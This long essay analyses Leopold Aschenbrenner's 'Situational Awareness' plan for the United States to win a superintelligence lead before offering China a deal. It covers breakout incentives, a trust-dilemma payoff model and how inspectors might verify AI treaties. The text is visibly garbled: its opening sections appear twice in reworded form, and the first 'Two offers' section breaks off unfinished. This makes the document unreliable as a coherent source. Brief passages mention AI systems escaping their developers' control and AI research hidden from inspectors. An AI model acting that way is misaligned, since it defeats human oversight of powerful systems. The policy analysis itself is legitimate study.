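# Lead first, deal later: the plan in Situational Awareness for negotiating with China over superintelligence

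## What does Situational Awareness propose?

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a 165-page series of essays on how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will outdo people at cognitive work and what the United States should do about it. It proposes that the United States first secure a clear lead over China in the most powerful AI, and offer China an agreement only once both sides can see who will win. Aschenbrenner cites as a precedent the US offer to help other countries with civilian nuclear technology, in return for which they accepted an international regime against the spread of nuclear weapons.

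### The author and his readers

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian. He worked for the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems far smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), Aschenbrenner said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shown to three outside researchers. He said a major reason for the firing was a memo in which he had warned the board that the company could not protect its secrets from foreign spies. OpenAI denies that the security warnings led to his departure. His plan begins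 with the same problem, the security of the AI companies.

The series came out on the day of the interview, which the Dwarkesh Podcast dates to 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner was also starting a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which buys shares in the chip, infrastructure and power companies that stand to gain if his forecasts are right. Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Axios warned readers in an early summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, that he invested in AI and so had a stake in the matter. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Goldman that the fund shows conviction because Aschenbrenner has backed his views with his money. These two views are compatible, and neither is much evidence of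 whether the plan for China is a good one.

The essays circulated well beyond the AI world, including among policymakers and national security officials. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought that some general would read them and conclude that the government had to act. A specialist in AI governance was less impressed, telling Goldman that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. Among researchers who worry about AI catastrophes, some agreed with most of the predictions and were glad they had found an audience, while others felt that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch.

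### Terms and dates

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Aschenbrenner's practical test is whether a model could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he finds it "strikingly plausible" that one will be able to by 2027. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work. In his account, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, which is very rapid progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI.

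Aschenbrenner bases his forecast on extrapolation, measuring growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The computing power used for the largest models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly tripling, and better algorithms add about as much again. Together they raise effective computing power about tenfold each year, not counting the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out long tasks independently. By his rough comparison, such growth took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student in four years, and he expects another jump of that size by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could then work on AI research. He thinks they could make five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, a decade's worth at the current rate, in a year or less.

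Situational Awareness predicts AGI in about 2027, some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. This leaves little time for diplomacy, because the government project, the lead over China and the agreement with China all have to fit into about three years.

### What the lead is for

Situational Awareness makes a military case for leading in a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent researchers could squeeze a century of military technology into less than a decade, and that a lead of one to three years would then give as great a military advantage as the American-led coalition had in the Gulf War of 1991. With technology perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead, the coalition destroyed one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while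 the Iraqis lost more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner says the advantage would probably hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The whole plan depends on this decisive advantage, meaning military superiority great enough to defeat a major power, including by disabling its nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner supports the claim only with the analogy and a list of possible technologies, and offers no model or war game. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress. In the interview, he told Patel that he was "pretty confident" of the advantage after two years with superintelligence and robots, and called anything earlier a possibility.

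A lead also allows time for safety work, which Aschenbrenner considers nearly as important. Nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people. He thinks a responsible developer might have to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or divert much of its computing power to safety research, and a country only two months ahead of its rival would not dare do either. He therefore argues for a "healthy lead" over rivals, one large enough to allow delay for safety, and gives two years as an example. On his timeline, a two-year lead would mean that when the United States reached superintelligence in 2030, China would be where the United States had been in 2028, at the start of the intelligence explosion.

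### The sequence

Aschenbrenner's plan can be summarized in six steps, though he never lists them. They come mostly from two chapters of Situational Awareness, the one on China and *The Project* (Part IV), each of which he wrote to stand on its own.

1. **Secure the laboratories.** China can already build power stations faster than the United States, so what keeps America ahead is its algorithms, and Aschenbrenner believes that Chinese spies could take those with little trouble. He guesses that within a few years the American advantage in algorithms might be worth a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. The greatest prize is the trained model itself, since a thief who had a copy of an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion of his own. His remedies include severe vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work inside secure government facilities and physical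 protection for data centres. In June 2024 he gave the country 12 to 24 months before the key breakthroughs leaked, a period that ended in June 2026.

2. **Form The Project and an alliance of democracies.** The Project is his name for the government-led national effort that he expects to build superintelligence. It need not mean outright nationalization; he imagines a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, with ties like those between the Pentagon and Boeing. Around it he wants a close alliance on the pattern of the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would bring the laboratory DeepMind, Japan and South Korea the chip supply chain, and NATO countries a broader industrial base.

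3. **Gain a healthy lead.** With the secrets safe and the computing power on American soil, the alliance pulls well ahead. It can then spend part of its margin on safety.

4. **Let rivals see that they will lose.** The lead has to be visible. China must come to believe that no effort of its own will close the gap.

5. **Make the offer.** The United States puts a deal to China and other adversaries, partly to head off what Aschenbrenner calls "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western effort.

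6. **Enforce the regime.** America uses its position to impose safety norms on the rest of the world and to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from building weapons with superintelligence of their own. It also shuts down any system that escapes control in somebody else's careless project.

The later steps depend on the first, which Aschenbrenner did not expect to happen. He told Patel that the secrets "probably won't be locked down" and that the bad scenario was the likely one. When pressed, he softened this, saying he was not confident that security would fail, but that nobody was doing the work. A few minutes later, he said the deal with China was possible only if the laboratories were secure. These remarks suggest that the plan describes what he hoped could still happen rather than how he predicted relations with China would go.

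### Two offers

Aschenbrenner proposes two easily confused bargains in different chapters. I call them "the China offer" and "the benefit-sharing offer".

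## What does Situational Awareness propose?

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a 165-page series of essays on how soon artificial intelligence (AI) will outperform people at cognitive work and what the United States should do about it. It proposes that the United States first secure a clear lead in the most powerful AI, then offer China an agreement only once both sides can see who will win. As a precedent, Aschenbrenner cites the deal in which the United States offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology, and in return they accepted an international regime against the spread of nuclear weapons.

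### The author and his readers

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated at 19 as valedictorian. He worked for the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed in November 2022. The next year he joined OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems far smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), he said the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shown to three outside researchers. He also said a major reason for the firing was a memo in which he had warned the board that the company could not protect its secrets from foreign spies. OpenAI denies that his security warnings led to his departure. His plan begins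 with the same problem, the security of the AI companies.

The series came out on the day of the interview, which the Dwarkesh Podcast dates to 4 June 2024. Aschenbrenner was also starting a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which buys shares in the chip, infrastructure and power companies that stand to gain if his forecasts are right. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, as Goldman (2025) reported in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. An early Axios summary, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned readers that he had a stake in the matter as an AI investor. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Goldman that the fund shows conviction because Aschenbrenner has backed his views with money. He could have both a financial stake and sincere conviction, but neither would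 show whether his plan for China is a good one.

Policymakers and national security officials passed the essays around. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought when he read them that some general would read them too and conclude that the government had to act. A specialist in AI governance told Goldman that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. Some researchers who worry about AI catastrophes agreed with most of the predictions and were glad they had found an audience, while others felt that he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch.

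### Terms and dates

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Aschenbrenner's practical test is whether a model could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer, and he finds it "strikingly plausible" that one will be able to by 2027. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work. In his account, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that results when AI systems do AI research.

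Aschenbrenner makes his forecast by extrapolating trends, which he measures in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The computing power behind the largest models roughly triples each year, a gain of about half an order of magnitude, and better algorithms add about as much again. Effective computing power therefore grows about tenfold a year, and he expects further gains from changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out long tasks by itself. By his rough comparison, such growth took OpenAI's models from preschooler to bright high-school student in four years, and he expects another jump of that size by 2027. Hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI could then work on AI research. He thinks they could make a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude at the current rate, in a year or less.

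Situational Awareness predicts AGI in about 2027, some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. The government project, the lead over China and the agreement with China all have to fit into about three years, which leaves little time for diplomacy.

### What the lead is for

Situational Awareness bases its case for leading on military power, in a chapter called "The Free World Must Prevail". Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligent researchers could squeeze a century of military technology into less than a decade, and that a lead of one to three years would then be worth as much as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, which was perhaps 20 to 30 years. The coalition destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks, while the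 Iraqis lost more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner also says the advantage would probably hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could disable them, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The whole plan depends on this decisive advantage, meaning military superiority great enough to defeat a major power, including by disabling its nuclear deterrent. He supports the claim with the analogy and a list of possible technologies, but no model or war game, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down. He told Patel that he was "pretty confident" of the advantage after two years with superintelligence and robots, and that it was possible earlier.

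A lead also gives developers time to work on safety, which Aschenbrenner treats as nearly as important. Nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people. He thinks a responsible developer might have to stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or divert much of its computing power to safety research, and a country only two months ahead of its rival would not risk that. He therefore wants a "healthy lead", a margin over rivals large enough to allow delay for safety, and gives two years as an example. That is a long lead on his timeline. When the United States reached superintelligence in 2030, China would be where the United States had been in 2028, at the start of the intelligence explosion.

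### The sequence

Situational Awareness describes the plan mostly in two chapters, the one on China and *The Project* (the fourth part). Aschenbrenner wrote each chapter to stand on its own and never lists the plan's steps, but there are six when the chapters are read together.

1. Secure the laboratories. China builds power stations faster than the United States does, so what keeps America ahead is its algorithms, and Aschenbrenner believes that Chinese spies could take those with little trouble. He guesses that within a few years the American advantage in algorithms might be worth a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. The greatest prize is the trained model itself, since a thief with a copy of an automated AI researcher could start an intelligence explosion of his own. His remedies include severe vetting and constant monitoring of staff, work inside secure government facilities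 and physical protection for data centers. In June 2024 he gave the country 12 to 24 months before the key breakthroughs leaked, a period that ended in June 2026.

2. Form The Project and an alliance of democracies. The Project is his name for the government-led national effort that he expects to build superintelligence. It need not mean outright nationalization; he imagines a joint venture of cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, with ties like those between the Pentagon and Boeing. Around it he wants a close alliance on the pattern of the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Britain would bring the laboratory DeepMind, Japan and South Korea the chip supply chain, and NATO countries a broader industrial base.

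3. Gain a healthy lead. With the secrets safe and the computing power on American soil, the alliance pulls well ahead. It can then spend part of its margin on safety.

4. Let rivals see that they will lose. China must come to believe that no effort of its own will close the gap.

5. Make the offer. The United States puts a deal to China and other adversaries, partly to head off what Aschenbrenner calls "last-ditch military attempts" to sabotage the Western effort.

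6. Enforce the regime. America uses its position to impose safety norms on the rest of the world and to stop Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from building weapons with superintelligence of their own. It also shuts down any system that escapes control in somebody else's careless project.

The plan depends on secure laboratories, which Aschenbrenner hoped for but did not expect. He told Patel that the secrets "probably won't be locked down". When pressed, he said he was not confident that security would fail, but that nobody was doing the work. He later said that the deal with China was possible only if the laboratories kept their secrets, so his own statements suggest that he thought the plan was unlikely to happen.

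### Two offers

Aschenbrenner proposes two bargains, in different chapters. The China offer, which takes up one short paragraph of "The Free World Must Prevail", goes to China and other adversaries. It comes "if and when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win", by which point they have no better choice. The benefit-sharing offer, in "The Project", goes to a wider circle of countries, including dictatorships. He cites three nuclear models for it: Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites; and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons.

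| | The China offer | The benefit-sharing offer |
|---|---|---|
| To whom | China and other adversaries | A broader group of countries, including non-democracies |
| When | Once it is clear that the United States will decisively win | No trigger in the essay; "on the road to AGI" in the interview |
| What the United States gives | Noninterference in their affairs; a share of the peaceful benefits | A share of the peaceful benefits; a pledge not to use superintelligence offensively against them |
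| What it asks | Nonproliferation and safety norms | No superintelligence project of their own; safety commitments on deployment; limits on applications with military uses |

The benefit-sharing offer is much more specific than the China offer. A country that accepts it knows what it must give up. As written, the China offer leaves unclear whether China would have to dismantle its own superintelligence effort, freeze it, or only keep the results from third parties. It also lacks the pledge against offensive use, which China would probably want more than any other country.

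In the interview, Aschenbrenner fills some of these gaps, but he also makes the bargains harder to tell apart by calling the deal with China itself "an Atoms for Peace arrangement". He adds the missing pledge that the United States would not use superintelligence against China, which could do as it liked at home and would get its "slice of the galaxy" once humanity expanded into space. He also adds a limit on computing power, some ratio that China may not exceed, "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever".

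Adding a ratio makes this a different kind of bargain from the NPT, under which a state without nuclear weapons agrees to have none. A ratio lets both sides keep a capability and fixes the balance between them, as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did for battleships. Aschenbrenner lists that treaty in a footnote among the limits that made matters less stable. He gives no figure for China. But earlier in the same conversation, while discussing data centers in the Middle East with Patel, he said that an American advantage of three to one was "not that great", because a rival with a third as much computing power could still run some 33 million excellent artificial scientists, perhaps enough to create terrible biological weapons. The ratio he would accept for China must therefore be much more lopsided than three to one.

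In the interview, Aschenbrenner also explains why the United States would negotiate even if it were winning. He supposes that both governments will be frightened by then. China would fear what a victorious United States might do, and the United States would fear a breakneck final race in which either side loses control of its systems or uses the new weapons.

### What the offer leaves unsettled

Aschenbrenner does not say who would decide that victory has become clear, or by what test. He told Patel that it must be clear to both Washington and Beijing, and that this would require tightly guarded secrets and a 100-gigawatt computing cluster in the United States, which would draw more than a fifth of the country's present electricity. He expects such a cluster in 2030, and superintelligence by the same year. If the offer has to wait for the cluster, the two governments would be negotiating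 about superintelligence as it was arriving, or after.

Verification gets even less attention. Situational Awareness uses the IAEA as a model for the benefit-sharing offer, but neither chapter covers who would inspect Chinese or American data centers or what inspectors would look for. The closest thing to an answer is the idea of opposing AIs from the interview. When Patel wondered whether China could get a credible promise of its share, Aschenbrenner replied that AIs would help with enforcement, and Patel did not pursue the point.

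Situational Awareness does not plan for China refusing a deal. Aschenbrenner reasons that China's leaders will know they cannot win, and so that "their only option is to come to the table". Elsewhere he is less confident of this. He says the nuclear regime he admires ultimately rested on American military power, and he told Patel that the United States should be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project", a reference to the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. Presumably the United States would turn to coercion if China refused, though he never says so.

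Aschenbrenner does not say how "noninterference" would apply to Taiwan, which Beijing regards as an internal affair and he regards as a free neighbor that China means to crush. Noninterference is also a problem within China's undisputed borders. Much of his case for winning is that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, with robot police who never mutiny and lie detectors that find every dissenter. Yet the deal would leave the Communist Party in power, promise not to interfere with it, and give it the peaceful benefits of the same technology. Perhaps he thinks this is worth accepting to avoid a war, or that the shared version would be too weak to serve a police state, but he argues for neither in the essay.

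### Forecast and recommendation

People sometimes answer objections to the plan by saying that Aschenbrenner was only predicting, and he does say this about one part of it. In *The Project*, he calls his main claim, that the government will not let a startup build superintelligence whatever anyone would prefer, "not normative, but descriptive." But in the same chapter he also makes normative claims, calling The Project the only sane option and saying that an early start would be better than a late one.

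Situational Awareness explicitly recommends that the United States win the race, lock down the laboratories at once, and seek a deal from a position of victory. When Patel asked why America should not approach China cooperatively from the start, Aschenbrenner first said that the series was primarily descriptive, then argued that an early agreement would not be stable.

Aschenbrenner both forecasts this plan and recommends it, and different evidence would count against each claim. The forecast can be checked against events. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a check of his predictions as of 21 May 2026, found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, but that the merger of laboratories, the trillions from Congress and the coalition of democracies had not appeared. His deadline for a government project runs to 2028, so it is too early to say that the forecast has failed. The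 recommendation could be wrong even if every forecast came true, because following it might bring about a worse race than the one he feared.

Some people fear that the essay could have such an effect. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to AI safety research, told Goldman that talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Aaronson worried that people in Washington who want to speed up AI at any cost would use the essay whether or not its author agreed with them. Aschenbrenner had also considered the danger that his essays would alert China to the stakes. He told Patel that it was a hard trade-off and that waking up Americans mattered more. Anyone in Beijing has been able to read the offer since June 2024, including its condition that China must first have lost.

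## Why does the essay say a treaty cannot come first?

Aschenbrenner puts the deal with China last because he believes an earlier treaty would not hold. Situational Awareness gives this claim one paragraph and a footnote, where he calls the hope for a treaty on AI safety "fanciful" and remarks that governments have struggled with climate treaties, which he considers a much easier problem. The plan's order depends on this claim, since the United States would have far less reason to race first if a treaty could hold before anyone had won.

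### The breakout argument

His reasoning has four premises and a conclusion.

- Premise 1: Superintelligence gives a country that has it a decisive advantage over countries that lack it.
- Premise 2: If the intelligence explosion is rapid, a lead of a few months may be enough to gain that advantage.
- Premise 3: A government that understands superintelligence well enough to fear it also understands what it could win.
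- Premise 4: Each party to an early treaty would therefore be tempted to start a secret crash program, and would expect the others to feel the same temptation.
- Conclusion: An early treaty would be unstable, because some party would break it or the others would fear that it was about to.

Arms-control specialists call such a dash "breakout": a party to an agreement suddenly tries to gain the advantage that the agreement forbids.

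Aschenbrenner hedges the conclusion by limiting it to a tight race in the early phase around superintelligence and saying only that the odds of a good-enough treaty "seem slim". They may well be, but he also doubts that anyone will secure the laboratories, as his own plan requires. He considers both courses unlikely to work and never compares their chances.

The claim about months matters most and has the least support. Aschenbrenner finds it plausible that the first superintelligences could win before anyone had deployed them widely, through hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders, or engineered pathogens. He is confident only of the slower version, which takes two years. A treaty would have a much better chance in that case, because a government would have to hide its work for most of the two years or count on its rivals to do nothing once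 they found it. A government that could win in three months might finish before its rivals had agreed on what their satellite images showed.

There is some reason to expect the slower version. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale expects progress from human level to strong superintelligence to take months or years, rather than the hours or weeks earlier writers imagined, because today's systems need long training runs. Several projects might then advance together, with none far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Pimpale also reports the objection that a new weapon may need physical experiments, a lot of power and integration into existing forces, which all take time however clever its designer is.

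This helps the case for a treaty less than it seems to. The rivals Pimpale describes stay close to one another because they all keep developing AI. Under a treaty they would have stopped, so one that cheated would have no rival close behind. Slow progress does, however, give inspectors more time to notice the cheating.

### Stable and unstable arms control

In a footnote to Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner explains why nuclear arms control could work in the 1980s and why he thinks AI is different. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals substantially but kept thousands of warheads each. If one had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it in retaliation, and a rogue state with a handful of bombs could not have overpowered either. Neither side had much to gain by cheating, so the agreements could survive some suspicion. But if both had disarmed completely,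 the first to rebuild even a small arsenal could have threatened to overwhelm the other.

Aschenbrenner thinks agreements are also unstable when technology is changing fast, and cites the naval limits between the world wars. An early ban on superintelligence would have both problems, since every party would start from zero while the technology changed fast.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to shape Cold War thinking about deterrence, had used the same argument against abolishing nuclear weapons. Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, pointed out that no treaty can remove the ability to build a bomb. A government that disarms keeps its experts and laboratories, and it could also keep some plutonium. He wrote that enough for one bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. The key measure is how many weapons a government could build and how soon.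 The United States took about five years to build its first two, but he thought India might now need only a few weeks. He concluded that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," because every former nuclear power would expect the others to rearm and would hurry to do so first. The winner could then bomb the others' facilities or demand their surrender.

Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling overestimated the power of a few bombs. He argued that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that wars end when armies face defeat. In his view, governments that had agreed to disarm would have accepted this and arranged a swift conventional response to any violation.

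The first half of this reply fails if superintelligence would give the decisive advantage Aschenbrenner describes, because it would then defeat armies too. The second half is still useful, because two governments that had agreed on a ban would probably have come to doubt that winning alone was worth the risk, unless one of them had signed in bad faith.

The nuclear comparison also suggests what a stable AI agreement would need. The superpowers could stop at thousands of warheads because a few more made little difference. Nobody has identified a level of AI capability beyond which more makes little difference, and if AI systems can improve AI, there may be none short of superintelligence. To remedy a rearmament race, Schelling tentatively proposed that all sides jointly build small deterrent forces under inspection. An equivalent agreement for AI would let both countries keep strong systems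 but limit the gap between them. The ratio of computing power that Aschenbrenner suggested to Patel is a bargain of this sort, though it would heavily favor the United States.

### The trust dilemma

Aschenbrenner is probably right that any government that fears superintelligence will also want it, but the fear may still be stronger. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford argue against racing from the same premises as people who favor it. They assume, without argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, that governments know this, and that governments care above all about survival. They argue that such a government has good reasons not to race, because its rivals might attack before it finished, it might lose control of the system, and the few people in charge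 of the system might end democracy at home. It would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to.

Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so that neither can rely on a promise of restraint. In a trust dilemma, the best answer to restraint is restraint and the best answer to racing is racing. The two sides need only enough confidence in each other. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with invented payoffs, where a higher number is better for the country making the choice:

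| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman's printed table has the 2 and the 0 swapped, if the row player's payoff comes first, as is usual. This must be a slip. As printed, a country whose rival was racing would get 2 by holding back and only 1 by racing, so holding back would always be best and there would be no dilemma. In the text, they write that a country does better to race if its rival races, which fits the numbers above.

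How much confidence does restraint require? Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, and let b stand for the payoff of racing alone. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth bp + (1 − p). Holding back is better when

10p > bp + (1 − p), or p > 1/(11 − b).

When b is 2, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. When b is 9, that chance must be greater than one in two. When b is 10, no chance is high enough, because even a government certain that its rival would hold back would gain nothing by doing the same. When b is above 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

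The dispute with Aschenbrenner is therefore over how good it would be for one side to win alone. He writes of "the incentive (and the fear that others will act on this incentive)" to race ahead, which covers both games. Inspectors can reassure a government that races only because it fears its rival, but they cannot stop one that would race even if it knew its rival was holding back.

Katzke and Futerman do not derive their figure of 2, which makes a solitary win barely better than both sides racing. A rough estimate of b is the value of a clean win multiplied by the chance of getting one, counting war or loss of control as zero. If a clean win is worth 12, slightly more than mutual restraint, a one-in-six risk of disaster lowers b to 10. If it is worth 20, the risk has to be one in two to lower b that far. Aschenbrenner believes that freedom and democracy for the next century and beyond depend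 on who wins, and that a two-year lead would make the dangers manageable. A reader who agrees on both points could easily put b above 10.

Katzke and Futerman also say that countries need less confidence in each other to hold back as the gap in payoff between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is true only if the payoff of racing alone stays the same. The gap can be just as wide in a prisoner's dilemma, where a country does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back.

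Their worked example is less encouraging than their table. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as disastrous, whether or not China keeps control. A government concerned only with survival would build, since 10 percent is the lower risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would too, compared with about 11 percent in the table.

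The example leaves out the risk that building would start a war, which is a large part of Katzke and Futerman's case. Adding a separate 20 percent chance of a ruinous war would raise the total risk of building to 28 percent, and the United States would then do better to wait. But even in a trust dilemma, a government that considers its own project fairly safe will want something close to proof that its rival is holding back.

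### Could inspectors catch a breakout?

Inspections make breakout less attractive, because a cheat may have to face a rival that has resumed its own program. Katzke and Futerman suppose that both sides would go back to racing once a breakout became visible, for a payoff of 1. If winning alone is worth b and inspectors catch a share d of breakouts in time, breaking out is worth (1 − d)b + d. Restraint, which is worth 10, is better once d exceeds (b − 10)/(b − 1). Inspectors need to catch only 18 percent of breakouts when winning alone is worth 12, just over half when it is worth 20, and 91 percent when it is worth 100. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification need not be perfect, but the share inspectors must catch rises with the payoff from winning alone, and only breakouts caught in time count toward it.

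They expect a superintelligence project to be very hard to hide, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites can already see. They are more concerned that inspectors might see too much, a point they take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals secrets that would help an enemy. They also report that Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found this trade-off mildest for a technology whose military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and which is not deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

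AI in general fails on both counts, and Katzke and Futerman concede that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They think a superintelligence project would be distinct enough to cover separately. This is doubtful, because in Aschenbrenner's account superintelligence comes from the same companies, chips and data centers that already serve commercial customers, and those customers would want the useful systems that came before it.

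Superintelligence training can be separated from military AI to some extent. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the training clusters away from computers that run military AI. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also warn that inspection would be much harder if AI data centers were part of military installations. The Project would instead move the work into secure government facilities, so a country that followed the essay's plan would have more to hide from inspectors by the time it offered China a deal.

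Inspectors would have to check that known data centers were doing only what their owners declared, and that no secret ones existed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of evidence for a regime that covers the use of thousands of AI chips for months at a time. Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, though their effectiveness is unclear. The other layers are security features built into chips, taps on the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around these devices until research and development makes substantial progress. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that such hardware could confirm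 how much computing power a training run used and how large the model was. It would reveal nothing about data centers without it.

The best evidence on secret data centers comes from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which measures a site's size in H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. In a test the paper cites, an image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. A site with the computing power of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container.

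Deliberate concealment makes sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. They say their estimate of what satellites can find rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

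A hidden site with 100,000 chips could violate a treaty, but that may not be enough for a breakout to superintelligence. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At about 40 percent of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest limit in three days, and 100,000 would pass the highest in just under ten months. But the 100-gigawatt cluster in Aschenbrenner's forecast would draw about a thousand times as much power as 100,000 H100s. If training superintelligence takes anything like that much power, nobody will do it in secret.

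A breakout would be easier in known data centers. A country could expel the inspectors and use its commercial chips for AI research, much as Schelling's disarmed powers would go back to their laboratories. Its rivals would see this happen, but they would have to respond before the intelligence explosion ended. Koopmanschap and Barten favor gathering chips in monitored facilities where operators could cut the power to all of them at once. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's compliance, or what either would do about a violation. Katzke and Futerman think the prospect of war may be enough to enforce an agreement. This assumes that a government confident of winning within months would still fear war.

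Limits on chips would also leave researchers free to find better algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports research finding that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that needed fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size, but many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to test them. He lists 28 ways to enforce a ban on such research, including rewards for whistleblowers and automated reviews of code. He informally guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. A ban would be easier to enforce because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people are able to push the frontier forward. But AI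 systems may soon do much of this research themselves, and they are easier to copy and hide than people.

Waiting has some advantages for verification, since engineers would have time to improve the monitoring devices and Aschenbrenner expects AI itself to help enforce a deal. But better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100s. If the United States offers a treaty only after it has clearly won, inspectors may have to look for much smaller data centers than they would today.

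## Does the history of arms control support the sequence?

Aschenbrenner believes the United States has carried out a plan like his before. It shared peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for nonproliferation, and Situational Awareness calls this bargain "the only path that's been shown to work."

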